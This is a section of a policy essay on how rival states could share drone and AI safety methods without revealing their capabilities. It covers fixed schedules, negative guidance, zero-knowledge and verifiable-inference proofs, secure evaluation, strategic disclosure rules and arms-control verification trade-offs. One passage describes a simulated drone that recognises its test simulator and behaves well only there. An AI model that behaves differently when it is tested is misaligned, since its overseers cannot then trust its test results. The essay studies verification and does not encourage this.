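### Making the offer routine

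In the earlier example, a giver with a six-hour drone swarm offered help 60% of the time and a giver without one 20% of the time, so an offer raised the recipient's belief in the swarm from 30% to 56%. If both kinds of giver make offers 60% of the time, the calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30

The belief stays at 30%, and it would also stay there if no offer came.

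A giver can reveal less by sharing on a fixed schedule, such as by sending a package every January whatever the state of its own programme. It has to adopt the schedule before it has a capability to hide, or the recipient will wonder what prompted it. It should also keep the packages roughly the same size because, as Guest and Williams warn, a developer that suddenly steps up its precautions may appear to have much more capable systems.

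A schedule hides what an offer would reveal about the giver, but it makes any departure from the schedule more revealing. Suppose a giver with a swarm would skip a delivery 10% of the time, because everything useful it could send that year is secret, and a giver without one would skip 2% of the time. A missed January delivery would then raise the recipient's belief that the giver has a swarm from 30% to 68%, a larger increase than the original offer caused. The schedule also causes delay. If the giver finds a dangerous fault in February, it can either wait eleven months to share the test for it or send a special warning and reveal that something has happened.

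Publishing a method for everyone removes another clue, the giver's choice of recipient. A state that sends a swarm test to a single rival probably believes that the rival is building swarms, whereas posting the test online may just be the state's usual practice. Publication also lets outside experts look for backdoors. The United States chose its Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, which a Belgian design won in 2000. Other countries adopted the standard partly because cryptographers around the world had tried to break it.

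The content and date of a publication can still be revealing, and so can a sudden end to publishing, as Flyorov showed. Publication also gives the method to every other state and armed group, so it suits only methods that would do little harm no matter who used them.

Rivals could instead pool their methods through an international body that removes the authors' names. Suppose a test appears that only a state with a swarm could have written, and four members are equally likely to have written it. If the recipient had put the chance that each of them has a swarm at 30%, its estimate for the giver becomes

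1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.48

A signed test would make the recipient 100% sure who wrote it. Anonymity gives only weak protection in a race between two states, because a recipient that didn't write the test will have a good idea who did. Engineers may also recognize each other's coding style. The body collecting the tests would see every submission, so members would have to trust its staff and might send only their least interesting work.

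### Sending less detail

A giver can also state what a safe drone must do and leave the recipient to work out how. For example, it could say that a drone must break off within two seconds of a recall order in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. The giver would not have to share a simulator, missions or code. The United States could explain the early PAL in a similar way because the idea was most of what a Soviet engineer needed.

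The recipient can still infer something about the giver's capability from the figures in a requirement. States seldom propose a standard that they can't meet, so a recipient given a two-second limit may conclude that the giver's drones respond within two seconds. The giver can weaken this inference by deriving the figure from the danger, for example from how far past a boundary a drone could fly before it became a threat. Sharing only a requirement would leave the recipient to write thousands of missions itself, so it would lose most of the time that the drone package was meant to save.

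A giver can also withhold detail by choosing safer subjects. Guest and Williams recommend safety techniques that do little to make AI more useful, such as those for keeping systems safe when they interact, detecting unusual behaviour, and stopping systems from seeking excessive influence. This mainly limits how much know-how the rival gains. Guest and Williams acknowledge that techniques for interacting systems could still reveal capabilities if they depend on details of those systems. The choice of subject can also be revealing. If one side talks mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude that the first side's cyber abilities have improved.

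An agenda drawn from public documents is weak evidence about either side's secret work. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, for example, looks for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and sets aside subjects that would be too sensitive. However, this method leaves out any danger known only from secret systems.

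A giver can hide some of its current capability by sharing only methods that are at least three years old, which show the recipient what the giver's programme used to look like. But a recipient that knows the delay can try to correct for it. Suppose three-year-old tests were written for swarms of 50 drones. If the recipient knows that swarm sizes double every 18 months, it can estimate that the giver now uses swarms of about 200. If it knows only that the doubling time is between one and three years, its estimate could be anywhere from 100 to 400. Old methods therefore hide the most when progress is hard to predict, but they are also least useful then, because a test written for 50 drones may miss failures that appear only among 200.

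The recipient can still study what is missing. To make omissions less informative, the giver can leave out the same subjects every time, whether or not it has anything to hide. For decades the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. Because the answer was the same for every ship, it revealed nothing about any of them. But in 1985 New Zealand, whose government did not allow nuclear-armed ships into its ports, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. Similarly, a giver that never includes naval missions will be unable to help when the danger is at sea.

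### Commenting on the recipient's own designs

In another approach, the recipient describes its own design and the giver says only whether it is on the right track. American officials called this "negative guidance" when they considered it for French nuclear weapons in the 1970s. France was an ally and the guidance concerned warhead design, so the case illustrates the technique better than it illustrates safety help between rivals.

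Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed the practice in a 1989 article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. American law restricted the transfer of weapon designs, and the Americans got around it indirectly by commenting on French ideas. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011) compares the method to the game of twenty questions. It quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, explaining that the Americans could critique French work and say, "That's the wrong way."

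Declassified documents confirm only part of Ullman's account. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on a warhead's trigger in the summer of 1973. In 1975, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the law was a barrier and that the White House had promised only to look at the problem. The available documents don't show when the guidance began. The wider programme also included advice on nuclear safety procedures, which was less controversial within the US government than help with missiles.

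Negative guidance, in which the giver says only what won't work, can transfer a lot of know-how even if the giver never describes its own designs. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one design from about a million (2²⁰), if the recipient asks good questions. The answers also reveal capability, because a giver that knows a method is wrong may have tried it. Limiting the number of questions helps, since five answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities. The giver should also refuse whole categories of question in advance, because the recipient can infer from a refusal mid-conversation that it has come close to something important.

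When the giver answers the rival's questions, the rival reveals more than the giver because it has to describe its work before it gets an answer. That makes the arrangement attractive to a giver that doesn't know the gap between its own capability and the rival's. The rival would probably accept it only for a narrow problem, such as why its drones ignore late orders to break off, and only if it could describe the problem without describing the whole drone.

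### Proving a claim without showing the system

When the recipient wants evidence that a method works, or a promise that the giver's own drones are safe, the giver can limit how much detail the recipient may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, limited cameras on observation flights to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply an aircraft of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

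Rivals could report a drone's test results only as a violation rate above or below 1%. A recipient with a file of 3,000 missions without a violation could infer a rate below about 0.1%, but under this rule it would learn only that the rate is below 1%. The rule would also withhold the details the recipient's engineers could use most, such as a pattern of violations after late orders.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a giver with two covered cups might want to prove that both hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

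1. Both sides agree that each cup holds fewer than 100 marbles.
2. The giver secretly fills two bags, each with enough marbles to bring one cup up to 100.
3. The recipient decides at random which bag to empty into which cup.
4. They count the marbles. If the cups were equal, both now hold exactly 100, whatever they held before.

If the giver lied and the cups held 30 and 20, it could prepare bags of 70 and 80 to bring each cup to 100. But if the recipient emptied the bag of 80 into the cup of 30, that cup would hold 110 and the other 90. The recipient would catch the lie half the time, so the chance of missing it in ten rounds with fresh cups and bags is 1 in 1,024. An honest giver always passes, and the recipient sees only the number 100.

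Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a similar check for nuclear warheads in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). An inspector checks whether an object the owner says is a warhead matches one known to be real. Neutrons pass through each object into detectors that the owner has secretly preloaded with the negative of the expected image, and the inspector chooses which detectors to use with which object. If the objects match, the image and its negative add up to a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design. A team including Glaser and Goldston later tested the method on metal cubes. The main difficulty with the method is that the inspector needs at least one warhead that is certainly real, perhaps chosen at random from a deployed missile.

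An AI system's answer is the result of a very long calculation, and cryptographers can prove that someone performed a calculation correctly. The giver first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the giver to one set of model weights without revealing them. The recipient then supplies a test, and the giver returns the model's answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The recipient can check the proof much faster than the giver can make it.

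Making the proof is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (2025) reports less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Suppose a drone's software runs a model once a second to make decisions on a six-hour mission, which is 21,600 runs. At those speeds, one machine would need about six days to prove all the runs for a model like GPT-2, and more than seven months for the larger model.

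The recipient could ask for proofs of a sample instead. If the giver had first committed to a record of every decision and had faked 5% of the entries, a random sample of 60 would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 15 hours. But if the giver had faked only the single decision when its drone crossed the boundary, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Even proofs of every decision can't show that the model in the simulator is the one aboard the real drones.

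A secure evaluation avoids the computation these proofs require. The giver loads its model onto a sealed computer that both sides have inspected, and the recipient loads its secret test. The computer runs the test, releases only an agreed result such as pass or fail, and erases everything else. Both sides have to trust the hardware, which is hard if one of them made the chips. They also have to limit the number of tests, because five pass-or-fail tests, each chosen based on the previous results, are enough to place a swarm's maximum size in one of 32 bands.

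These methods can hide a system's weights and most of its design, but not the claim the giver is proving. If the giver proves that 200 of its drones can stay within their orders for six hours, the recipient learns that the giver has such a swarm, with more certainty than if the giver had merely said so. The giver therefore has to choose a claim that would reveal little if everyone believed it, for example that a small program keeps any drone from crossing a boundary.

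Better proofs may even put pressure on a giver to disclose more. If a state that wants to look strong can prove its swarm's endurance without helping anyone jam it, it risks less by disclosing. More states will then offer proof, and the recipient will judge those that don't to be weaker.

### Choosing in advance what a message will mean

Rules for vague messages can also change how a recipient behaves. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, examines how much someone can gain by choosing what evidence another person will see. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge would convict nobody. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of those implicated are guilty,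 so the judge convicts everyone the investigation implicates, which is 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works and still can't do better by ignoring it.

A giver could use the same idea to keep a recipient calm. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 60% chance that the gap is small and a 40% chance that it is large, and will skip its safety tests only if it thinks a small gap is more likely. The giver can commit to one of several rules before it learns the size of the gap.

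| Rule | How often the recipient skips its tests |
|---|---|
| Send the same message whatever the gap | 100% |
| Always report whether the gap is small or large | 60% |
| Send a standard message for every large gap and two-thirds of small gaps, and admit to the rest | 20% |

Under the last rule, the giver sends the standard message in 80% of cases, half with a large gap and half with a small one. A recipient that gets this message thinks the gap is equally likely to be large or small, and keeps testing. It skips its tests only in the remaining 20% of cases, when the giver admits that the gap is small. Without these admissions, the standard message would carry no information, and the recipient would return to its original estimate of a 60% chance that the gap is small.

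A rival would find it hard to believe that the giver will follow this rule. Once the giver knows that the gap is small, it would rather send the standard message every time. The rival can foresee this and will ignore the message unless something holds the giver to the rule. No court will enforce it, the evidence is secret, and a new government may not feel bound by the old one's promise. Because the rule depends on chance, the rival also can't tell whether the giver is following it from the two or three messages it might get in a decade.

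A giver can keep to a limit on disclosure more easily if the rule is simple. For example, it could let an outside evaluator see its capability and announce only which of two broad categories it falls into. It could also build the limit into equipment, as the Open Skies Treaty did with its cameras. But a giver that wants to look strong may be tempted to prove that it is at the top of its category. If others do the same, unravelling begins again, because those that stay silent will be assumed to be weaker and will come under pressure to disclose too.

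In the example, revealing large gaps helps because the recipient would otherwise assume a small gap and skip its tests. If it had put the chance of a small gap at 30%, it would have kept testing without any disclosure. A policy of revealing every large gap would then do harm, because the recipient would infer a small gap from silence and skip its tests 30% of the time. A giver should therefore consider revealing a large lead mainly when its rival wrongly believes that the race is close.

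How large a lead must be before revealing it improves safety depends on the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, revealing the gap between two bitter rivals could make the leader safer only if the laggard had no more than about half the leader's capability. If luck can still decide the race, even a laggard far behind may keep taking risks. The laggard may also fear what the giver will do after winning, so the giver should offer some assurance about its intentions when it reveals its lead.

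### Methods that need close contact

All these designs suit a method that the giver can write down, but some of the most useful safety work also needs tacit knowledge. An experienced tester might notice that a simulated drone obeys its orders suspiciously well because it has learned to recognize the simulator. She might be unable to explain in a manual how to spot this, but she could teach a colleague by working beside him for a month. The giver can't remove details from a month of conversation in advance, as it could from a manual.

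The French programme shows that officials may have little control over such contact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Kissinger personally decided what the French would learn, and Ullman conceded that officials took care not to exceed existing limits on disclosure. Yet the Wilson Center recounts that the former officials Ullman interviewed had no confidence that anyone really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner. Guest and Williams add that participants in a dialogue may reveal capabilities on purpose because they think it will build trust.

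Arms control runs into a closely related problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. In their model, one state agrees not to arm, and the other relies on spies and satellites to catch it if it does. Leaving out discounting, the deal can hold only if

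(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is how much better off the two states are with the deal than without it, G is what the cheater gains from new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

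With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 5 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, τ must be at least one third. If spies and satellites would detect only a fifth of secret efforts, which is below that threshold, the deal needs inspectors, and they may notice much else. Voluntary reports can also reveal too much, because readers may infer things from them that the state didn't report.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which other countries could count without inspectors.

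A gift of safety methods is easier in one respect, because the giver doesn't have to check whether the recipient uses a method that is in the recipient's own interest. A simple method therefore needs no inspectors. The trade-off still applies if the giver wants proof that its help worked, or if the method is complex, because engineers then have to see the systems they are trying to make safer.

Better technology may not ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve the monitoring of an agreement, but can also make spying more effective, so that transparency poses a greater risk to security. The same is probably true of safety packages, because a recipient that learns little from 3,000 scripted missions today can keep the file and analyse it again in five years with a better model.

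The two sides could make close contact safer by working on a system that belongs to neither of their programmes. They might build a simple training drone together, give it known faults, and let their engineers practise finding them. The Americans and Soviets did something comparable in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when their scientists worked together to measure the size of nuclear tests and could concentrate on the measuring instruments instead of the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control negotiations progress.

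This kind of contact doesn't require friendship. According to Brookings (2026), its unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security has survived periods of high tension because both sides saw an interest in continuing, rather than because they trusted each other. But participants in that dialogue discuss ideas, while engineers sharing a workbench would have many more chances to reveal something by accident. The engineers would also learn from a training drone only about faults that someone had already thought to build into it. If the giver's newest swarm has begun to fail in an unfamiliar way, the giver's engineers would have to decide whether to mention it.
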